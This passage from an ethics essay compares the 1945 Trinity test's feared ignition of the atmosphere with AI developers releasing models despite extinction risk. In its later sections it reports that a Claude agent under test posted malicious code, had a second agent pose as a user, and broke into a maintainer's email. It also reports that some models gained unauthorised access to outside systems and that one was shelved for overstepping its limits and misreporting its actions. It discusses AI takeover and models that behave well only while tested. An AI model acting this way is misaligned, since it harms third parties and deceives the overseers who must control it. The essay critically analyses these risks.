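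### Who decided to go ahead

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, and Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, gave the final order for the test. Daniel Ellsberg, who later wrote about the history of American nuclear planning, found no evidence that the scientists had ever told the country's civilian leaders about the danger of ignition. But Serber's story about the document suggests that at least some officials in Washington had heard of the danger.

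In Germany the question did reach the head of state. Inside Science quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and got no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". But the Germans gave up on a bomb for other reasons, mainly doubt that they could build one in time.

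### Three in a million

Many accounts of Trinity include a figure for the risk that the physicists supposedly accepted. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. She reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, but Inside Science quotes Buck as writing "three in one million".

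In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability, and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Nautilus raises doubts about the interview, because many of the remarks Buck attributes to Compton repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

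The calculations also make the story hard to believe. They compared the energy the air would gain with the energy it would lose, and "short by a factor of 60" does not convert in any obvious way into a probability of "slightly less than three in a million". Compton may have had a threshold in mind, and Bethe could not rule that out. But Buck's article is weak evidence that anybody used one before the test.

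Bethe was right that the laws of physics either allow a bomb to ignite the air or don't. But people can still be unsure whether a calculation is correct, and that uncertainty can be expressed as a probability. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about catastrophic risks in general in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a calculation implies that a disaster is impossible, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake. If such a mistake would leave a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the overall risk is one in a million.

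So, given the chance of a mistake, a few in a million might have been a reasonable estimate of the risk. That doesn't settle whether the risk was acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting the people who would never have been born.

### Whether the test was wrong

In the fact-relative sense, the danger of ignition gave no reason against the test, because ignition was impossible from the start. This holds whether "the facts" include the actual result or only the objective chances. The evidence that ignition was impossible is much stronger than the world's survival alone. According to Wiescher and Langanke, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory took measurements in the early 1950s showing that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.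 In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium as the water contains and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The fallout from the test, which drifted over people living nearby, is a separate matter.

Whether the Trinity test was wrong, given the evidence the physicists had, depends partly on how far they could trust their calculations. In 1954 American designers badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They expected six megatons and got 15, according to a picture caption in a recent reprint of Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). FPRI (2015), an American foreign policy institute, traces the error to a reaction in lithium that the designers had wrongly thought unimportant.

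The 1946 report couldn't rule out an overlooked process like the one at Castle Bravo. But Bravo's designers were wrong by a factor of 2.5, and an error of that size would hardly have mattered to a calculation with a margin of 60 at temperatures no bomb could reach. The designers had also been trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas the theorists who studied ignition deliberately chose the most dangerous assumptions, so their conclusion could be right even if many of their numbers were wrong.

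Whether the test was wrong also depends on whether the physicists could have checked further. Compton wrote in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer had agreed they needed more experiments to be sure. But the measurements at Oak Ridge required an accelerator built for the purpose, so waiting for them would probably have meant postponing the test until after the war. Compton later told Buck that it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But by July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the reason for hurrying was the war with Japan.

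Other checks would have taken almost no extra effort. Somebody could have shown Compton the calculations, or asked a physicist who hadn't worked on them to look for mistakes. Konopinski and his colleagues could have written their full report before the test instead of a year later. It was careless to skip these checks when so much was at stake, though none of these checks would have given a knowledgeable physicist much more reason to expect ignition.

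On this count the test was probably not wrong in the evidence-relative sense, unless any risk of extinction is too much. The physicist Percy Bridgman came close to that view in March 1946, when the navy was planning to explode a bomb underwater. He wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. Bridgman was mostly afraid that the public would turn against science, and he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. Taken as a rule, his remark would forbid almost any experiment under new conditions, because no calculation can remove every chance of a mistake.

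The belief-relative verdict may differ from person to person.

| Person | What he seems to have believed | Wrong in the belief-relative sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Bethe | Ignition was impossible | No |
| Enrico Fermi | Ignition was not a real danger | No |
| Edward Teller | The danger was remote, but greater than it would be for later bombs | Probably not |
| James Conant, Groves's scientific adviser | Ignition was a subject for jokes, until he saw the flash | Probably not |
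| Arthur Compton | The danger may have been real but very small | Only if it is wrong to run such a risk knowingly |

Forty-six years after the test, Bethe told Horgan that he had worried only about the initiator, a part he had helped to design, because the bomb would fizzle if the initiator failed. Hindsight bias may by then have strengthened his memory of being certain. He was more guarded soon after the war, when Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea, though he may also have been thinking of bombs not yet built.

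Bethe also remembered Fermi offering to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, as a joke to relieve the tension. A letter to Time called it "completely false" that Fermi had bet on a worldwide disaster. The two accounts are compatible if nobody meant the bet seriously. Conant had heard the jokes, and when the light lasted much longer than he expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere really had caught fire.

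Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that there was not the remotest possibility that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that the risk had been greater at Trinity because the theorists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to exaggerate the contrast. But the letter is closer to the event than any of the interviews, and it suggests that at least one expert didn't think the risk at Trinity had been zero.

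### What a safe test shows

The engineer at the bridge began by thinking a 1% risk and a 50% risk equally likely. One safe crossing raised her confidence in the 1% risk to about 66%. The table continues the example, assuming that the true risk is the same each time and that the trials are independent.

| Safe trials so far | Confidence that the risk is 1% | Chance of disaster on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
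| 0 | 50% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 66% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 80% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 97% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.1% |

After one success she is right to feel safer, but the next trial is still about as dangerous as a round of Russian roulette. She learns this quickly only because one of her two figures is so high.

The risk of ignition differed from the risk in Russian roulette, where each spin of the cylinder creates a new chance of death. If physics had allowed a bomb like Trinity to ignite ordinary air, every similar bomb would probably have done so. One safe explosion was therefore strong evidence that the next bomb of the same kind would be safe too.

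Trinity didn't ignite the atmosphere, but this was weaker evidence that larger bombs wouldn't. Trinity yielded about 20 kilotons, and Wiescher and Langanke write that the fear of a chain reaction persisted throughout the testing programme because more powerful bombs reduced the estimated margin of safety. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, and it didn't ignite the atmosphere either.

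Even if Trinity had settled the physics, it would have shown little about who had judged the risk well beforehand. Suppose one physicist had put the chance of ignition at one in a million and another had put it at 30%. After the test, both could agree that a similar bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. If we had trusted their judgment equally before, our confidence in the first physicist should rise only from 50% to about 59%, since the second also thought ignition was unlikely. Their calculations would be better evidence of whose estimate was more reasonable.

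### If nobody would be left to notice

If Trinity had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have been alive the next day to record it, whereas an engineer will still be around if a bridge falls. Anyone who looks back at the history of nuclear tests is bound to find that none of them ended the world, however dangerous they were. It can therefore seem that we can learn nothing from our survival about how dangerous the tests were.

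Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. The shadow is the part of the past that nobody could observe, because a disaster there would have left no observers. Suppose a disaster had probability P of happening, and humanity had probability Q of surviving it. Among the histories in which people exist to look back, the share that include the disaster is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. People who estimated the danger from how often such disasters occurred in their own past would therefore greatly underestimate it. If nobody could survive the disaster, they would never find one in their past.

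Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), accepts that some disasters could never appear in our past, but denies that this biases our estimates of risk. The case of the woman who slept while a man fired a revolver at her illustrates why. Suppose she wakes and learns about the shot, and that the gun was equally likely to be one with a 1% chance of firing or one with a 50% chance. She could never have woken to find that it had killed her, but she was much more likely to wake if it was the safer gun. She should therefore be about 66% confident that it was, just like the engineer.

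The argument for the shadow goes wrong here if it takes her being alive for granted. Her being alive is evidence about which gun it was, and she has to count it once. After that, finding that the gun didn't kill her adds nothing, because, given that she is alive, she was certain to find this whichever gun it was.

Defenders of the shadow can reply that the universe may contain many inhabited planets. Even if nuclear tests usually destroyed them, a few would survive by luck, and everyone on those planets would see a reassuring record. The existence of *some* survivors would then be no evidence of safety. But people in 1945 also knew that this particular planet, where they had been living before the test, had survived it, which was more likely if the test was safe. Thomas's view therefore seems right about Trinity, whatever we should think about disasters that might have happened before there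 were any people.

The selection effect still matters in practice, because people can't discover a risk of extinction by trial and error, the way engineers learn from bridges that fall. Nobody would have survived to learn from an ignited atmosphere. Physicists could have learned from an alarming result at the Oak Ridge accelerator, because they would have survived to read it.

### Entitlement to run a risk that was nil

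Suppose a second team had tested an identical bomb in 1945 after hearing Teller's question and deciding not to look into it. Their bomb would have been no more likely to ignite the atmosphere than the Los Alamos team's. We could later tell both teams that the risk had been nil, but the second team would have had no right to rely on that when it ran the test. It would have gambled with everyone's life on a question that Bethe could largely answer in a few hours.

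The measurements at Oak Ridge confirmed that one of the assumptions in the calculations had been on the safe side, which is evidence that the real theorists had been careful. But the measurements couldn't have been among the grounds for proceeding in 1945, and neither could Bethe's remark in the 1970s that ignition was "simply impossible". If Groves and Oppenheimer were entitled to go ahead, it was because of the work that Bethe, Konopinski and others had done by then.

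The rest of humanity was never in danger from ignition, just as the man on the park bench was never in danger from a blank. People alive in 1945 could still have had a complaint against anyone who believed the danger was real and accepted it on their behalf. If Compton did think the chance was just under three in a million, they could object that he had decided for all of them that this was small enough.

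## AI developers who take a serious risk and cause no catastrophe

The physicists at Los Alamos worried that a single explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and within seconds of it they knew that it had not. AI companies may face a danger as great every time they build a more capable model. The question here is whether they will have acted wrongly if they impose a serious risk of catastrophe on everyone alive and no catastrophe ever happens. The question is conditional because people disagree about how large the risk is and nobody knows yet how things will turn out.

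The worst fear is that AI systems will take control of the world from humans and perhaps kill them all. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who compared AI with Trinity in August 2025, argues that people could build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking needed to seize control, and that they could do so fairly soon. Unless they make sure that its goals match human values, he argues, it may have very different goals and put them before human welfare. He thinks the claim about timing is the most debatable.

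### A taxi and an opening bridge

He begins with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest family members when a bridge starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Almost anyone would say no. The jump would save the four people 20 minutes in total and cause 0.04 deaths on average, or about one death for every eight hours saved. If the driver jumped without asking and landed safely, his passengers would get home early and would be right to be furious.

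Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He mentions three differences, each of which he thinks makes Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. First, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Second, far more is at stake, since GPT-5 might do a great deal of good but eight billion people could die. Third, the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked hardly anyone.

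The lack of consent clearly counts against Altman. The other two differences are less clear, because an unknown probability might be far below 1%, and a large enough benefit can be worth some risk. The gain in the taxi case is only five minutes, so the case is little help in judging a risk when the gain might be a cure for cancer. OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month, and no catastrophe followed.

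Häggström also sees a parallel between Trinity and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The company had considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, two abilities central to many stories of AI catastrophe. It concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" this, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had similarly asked for further work, but only after Trinity. OpenAI published its caveat along with the model, so it knew about the gap in its evidence when it released GPT-4. The safe release is consistent with OpenAI's conclusion, but it doesn't show whether that level of confidence was enough to justify releasing the model.

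### How a small risk adds up

Häggström accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. Even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in global disaster, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He wouldn't object to a release that had one chance in 10^30 of ending civilisation. He would object to one chance in a million, because if everyone would die, the expected number of deaths is 0.000001 × 8 billion = 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

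Häggström doesn't think this sum settles the question. Pascal multiplied a tiny probability by an enormous stake in the same way to argue that even a slight chance of eternal reward is a reason to believe in God, and decision theorists still disagree about when such reasoning is sound. The sum also depends heavily on whether future people count. Nick Bostrom estimated that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If the deaths from extinction include them, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström now leaves future people out of the argument because he thinks the danger to everyone alive today is reason enough to act.

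In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that each of us should decide the highest risk of extinction from AI that we would accept. He called this number the "Faust parameter" and gave his own as 2%. Häggström warns that such a number is easy to misuse. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release is safe with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the probability that n releases are all safe is 0.98^n.

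| Number of releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe at 2% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 2.0% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 9.5% |

If each release carries a 2% risk of disaster, the total risk passes 50% with the 35th release. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700. Aaronson's figure was for continued AI development as a whole, so a company that applied it to each new model would be misusing it.

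Real releases aren't independent. If one model is harmless, a slightly improved version probably is too, so the total risk grows more slowly than in the table. But more capable models bring new dangers, which are what people mainly worry about. A clean record would also be weak evidence that the releases were safe. With a 2% risk each time, the chance of getting through 34 releases without a catastrophe is about even, so a clean record would be only about twice as likely if there had been no risk.

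### What the developers believe

Developers can't easily claim that they never thought of the danger. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern (reported in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

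The month before, an Anthropic researcher had said there was more than a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) identifies him as Evan Hubinger and adds that he meant within the next decade. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said "We need to slow down" in a CBS News interview (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

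Amodei gave his best-known estimate, a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, in 2023. Critics of the AI companies have collected it and others in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The former head of the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superintelligence said his figure was between 10% and 90%.

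These people weren't all estimating the same thing. Nolan describes Amodei's figure as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei was talking about something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which some people might survive. None of the figures comes from a calculation like the ones before Trinity, but they do show what some developers believe, which is what the belief-relative sense of "wrong" depends on. The critics point out that bridge engineers aim for less than one chance in 100,000 of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times as high.

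Amodei's 10% to 25% is the risk from the whole industry, not the amount that Anthropic adds to it, so it does not show that he is acting wrongly in the belief-relative sense. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes the arrival of powerful AI as a passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Suppose he believes it will come whatever Anthropic does, and that Anthropic makes it somewhat safer. If both beliefs were true, taking part might well be right, however high the total risk. A developer who believed her own company was adding several percentage points to the risk, and who carried on for the money, would not have this excuse.

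*Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that some developers don't believe their own risk estimates. They may accept the arguments in the abstract without expecting their own friends and children to die. This is guesswork about other people's minds, as the paper partly admits. If it is correct, such developers may be less clearly wrong in the belief-relative sense, but only in the same way as the adult who read "poisonous to infants" and failed to see the danger. They would still be ignoring evidence they find convincing enough to repeat in interviews.

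### What the evidence supports

The evidence-relative verdict doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance.

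However, a "catastrophe" in this study could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cause a loss that large. The results therefore aren't estimates of the probability of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their averages summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. But the experts put only five risks above 10% with practical safeguards in place, down from 18, so they thought developers and governments could reduce the danger a good deal.

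Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave a much starker warning in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as telling an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" and people would be unable to stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many would die. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

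Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. A week later, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

Some of his evidence concerns how AI systems already behave. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his example of a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainer got in the way, it set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the change was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

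This is alarming, but the agent was pursuing its assigned task, not its own plan to take over. Anthropic drew a similar distinction in its prospectus. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and that Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned tasks.

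Other people think the risk is much smaller. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. A common argument for less concern is that AI without advanced robots can only produce text. Häggström replies that AI agents already have internet access and a sufficiently persuasive system could get humans to act for it.

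A developer can estimate the risk without deciding which experts are right. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the worried experts are right, and that the risk of extinction is 10% if they are right and zero if they are wrong. Her overall estimate should then be 1%, or 80 million expected deaths. For her estimate to be as low as one in a million, she would have to be 99.999% sure that the worried experts were wrong. It is hard to see what evidence could make anyone that confident. The usual doubts about multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses have little force here, because 1% isn't tiny.

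Häggström concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. This seems reasonable, since they create the risk and know the most about it. Unless they can show this or have some other strong justification, releasing the model is wrong in the evidence-relative sense, even if it turns out to cause no catastrophe.

### What a safe outcome leaves unknown

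Developers will find it easiest to defend what they did as not wrong in the fact-relative sense. If no catastrophe happens, the main objection to their action no longer applies in that sense. But this wouldn't show that going ahead was better than waiting, which depends on what would have happened if they had waited.

After a successful jump, the taxi driver can easily compare what happened with the alternative, in which his passengers would have arrived safely five minutes later. Nobody could make that comparison for AI. If the companies had paused for five years, people might have had the same medicines five years later, with less upheaval, or a less careful company might have used the time to build something disastrous. We would see only what happened after the companies went ahead, and the absence of a catastrophe is compatible with either possibility.

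Developers could also avoid an AI takeover and still cause harm. Häggström expects even successful AI would cause havoc in every part of the labour market and transform society. These effects would count against going ahead in any comparison based on actual results.

On the chance reading of "the facts", a safe outcome might not remove the main objection. When a company releases a model, some of what the model will do is already settled, but much still depends on what users ask it to do, what tools they connect it to and whether somebody steals it. If some of this is truly undetermined, a release could carry a real chance of catastrophe and be wrong given the facts, even though no catastrophe happened.

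### Reasons for going ahead

The developers can defend what they are doing now, before anyone knows the outcome, and some of their arguments are serious.

Amodei expects powerful AI to bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development and peace. If he is right, delaying it would also let people die who could have been saved. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, so that each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a year's delay saves lives on average only if people use it to make AI safer and this lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million / 8 billion).

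This is a good reply to anyone who thinks waiting does no harm. But the threshold is very low compared with the risks that developers describe. Even if AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% or more, and thinks a year of safety research could remove a tenth of it, should prefer to wait. Counting lives also leaves out who gains and who loses. A person dying of cancer may want to take a gamble that a healthy child's parents might refuse.

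Aaronson defends his 2% by pointing to the other things that might wipe us out. Suppose these add up to a 10% risk of extinction, and that advanced AI would halve it to 5%. If AI adds a 2% risk of its own, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%, which is lower than the 10% without AI, so people who care only about survival should build it. If AI adds a 10% risk, the total is 14.5% and they should not. Aaronson's argument is sound, but a developer who accepts Amodei's estimate can use it only by assuming that the other risks are much higher.

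Developers probably rely most on the defence that rivals would build the technology anyway. Elon Musk, who had warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that he could be "a spectator or a participant" and preferred to participate. In that form, the defence hardly justifies taking the risk, just as an assassin who fires a fatal shot is not excused because a second assassin also fired one.

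A careful company has a better defense if it can say that it makes the AI race safer. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people is 20% without the company and 18% with it. The company then saves 160 million lives on average, even though it builds dangerous systems itself. If its entry instead makes its competitors hurry and raises the risk to 22%, it causes that many deaths on average. A safe outcome is likely in either case, so it wouldn't show whether the company had lowered or raised the risk.

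The industry's history is a reason for doubt. According to Häggström, DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have been sincere, but it added another competitor. Häggström compares this to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone does what seems best for themselves and all end up worse off.

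The race may also be less inevitable than the companies assume. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Christiano also argues that the companies protect their work so poorly that an adversary could steal it and race ahead. If so, some of their work to stay ahead may help their rivals. Christiano admits that few people share his view that the companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now.

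The same question arises between governments when the rivals are in China. The critics in *Making Sense of the Death Race* say that developers who really thought both outcomes would be terrible would at least propose a treaty. This is a fair test of sincerity, but a company that proposed a treaty could still be right that none would be reached.

Finally, developers can say that their safety work reduces the risk, and that they can study the dangers of advanced models only by building them. Häggström sees three problems with relying on their tests. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. A capable model might behave well because it knows that somebody is testing it. And testers have to run the model to test it, so part of the danger comes before the results. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well its models' goals match its intentions "may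 decline", and that capabilities may advance faster than safety measures. Developing a model with safety work is surely less risky than developing the same model without it, but that doesn't show that the risk is low enough.

| Defence | What has to be true | Does it depend on the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits are worth the risk | Waiting would cost more than it saves | No, if developers had good reason to expect the benefits |
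| A total risk of 2% is tolerable | The risk really is that low, and AI reduces other dangers | No |
| Rivals would build it anyway | Taking part makes the total risk lower | No, and a safe outcome wouldn't confirm it |
| Safety work makes the risk small | The methods work on the most capable models | No, though later evidence may show whether they worked |
| "It all turned out well" | No catastrophe happens | Entirely |

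Critics can test the first four defences today, without waiting for the outcome.

### Whom a safe outcome would vindicate

If fifty years pass without a catastrophe and the companies say this proves they were right to take the risk, we should ask, as with Gauguin, whether their success came from what they did or from chance.

A catastrophe might not happen for several reasons. The developers might have learned how dangerous goals arise in AI systems and how to prevent them, in which case they could reasonably take credit. It might turn out that such systems were never going to seize power, so there was never any risk, as at Trinity. The danger might have been real but happened not to materialise. Or governments might have forced the companies to slow down, as Christiano hopes they will, and then the credit would belong to the people who stopped them.

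After a safe outcome, people will be tempted to credit the developers' skill. Hindsight bias will make the danger look smaller than it did beforehand, and people will remember the warnings as hysterical. The prospectus and the Delphi study may help counter this bias because they record what developers and experts thought in advance, as the expert's estimate did in the flood experiment. By Amodei's own figures, there is a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. He therefore expects a good result, and getting one would not prove that a 10% to 25% risk was acceptable.

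It also matters to whom success would justify the risk. Shareholders, who stand to gain most, are the easiest people to persuade. Gauguin's family suffered for paintings that other people enjoyed. If AI cures diseases everywhere, most of the people it endangered will also benefit, which gives its developers a much better case than Gauguin's. Many of these people might be glad that the companies went ahead, but they can be glad of the result without thinking that anyone was entitled to risk their lives for it. Others will have lost their jobs or gained very little.

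Asking people first would have been better than relying on their gratitude afterwards, but it isn't obvious how to ask them. Häggström notes that doctors need each patient's informed consent, and that the same rule for large technical projects would give every person on Earth a veto. Hardly any such project could go ahead. He proposes democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A majority vote would still leave some people at risk against their will, as most laws do, but they would have had a say.

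If no catastrophe happens, the developers won't owe anybody compensation for one. They may still owe people an explanation of how large they thought the risk was and why they accepted it. Many people also know about the risk and some are already afraid, so it isn't a pure risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives".

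The developers' duties beforehand are more important, because they could never compensate for the loss afterwards. If everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or receive damages. Drivers can buy insurance, but Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a court valued each life at £2 million, the expected damages for a one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people would be £16 billion. For a 2% risk, they would be £320 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

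AI developers can't "own" the risk of the worst outcomes in Adams's sense. They can only take precautions, be honest and accept some outside control over their decisions, and they have to do so before anyone knows whether these measures will be needed.

### Judgments that didn't wait for the outcome

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to release it in October. According to Kanchwala (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026), the model did worse than the previous one on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do and one of how it reported its own actions.

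Judging the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't require knowing what the model would have done in public use. If a model oversteps its limits and misreports what it has done, that is a good reason not to give it to millions of people, even if it would have harmed none of them. The decision is also some evidence that safety tests can stop a release, which is more than Häggström expected of them in 2025. It doesn't address his point that a company has to run a dangerous model to test it.

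If OpenAI was right to hold its model back, no one will see the harm it prevented. Holding a model back leaves a company with only lost sales to point to, whereas a company that releases a risky model without causing a catastrophe can point to satisfied customers. People who judge by results will therefore tend to reward the risky release, even though it was the wrong decision.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection would stand even if the company always decided well, because the people at risk would still depend on its goodwill. Saeri and colleagues similarly found that experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but developers, governments and regulators the most responsible for dealing with them.

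Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires governments to act. They rely on the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying efforts to prevent serious and irreversible harm, and on the duty of states to protect the right to life. On their view, a state could fail in this duty even if no catastrophe happened. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. A very strict version of the principle would also have forbidden the Trinity test, and perhaps any delay in developing AI that might save us from some other danger.

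In November 2026, as Claims Journal reported, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. Unlike negligence plaintiffs, these groups want the court to act on the risk itself.

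The companies can use any defence that doesn't depend on the outcome. For example, they might persuade the court that a halt in California would only put more reckless developers in the lead. But they can't defend themselves by saying that no catastrophe has happened so far, because the groups are complaining about what might happen next. If the court lets the companies continue and no catastrophe follows, that won't show that the groups were wrong to sue.
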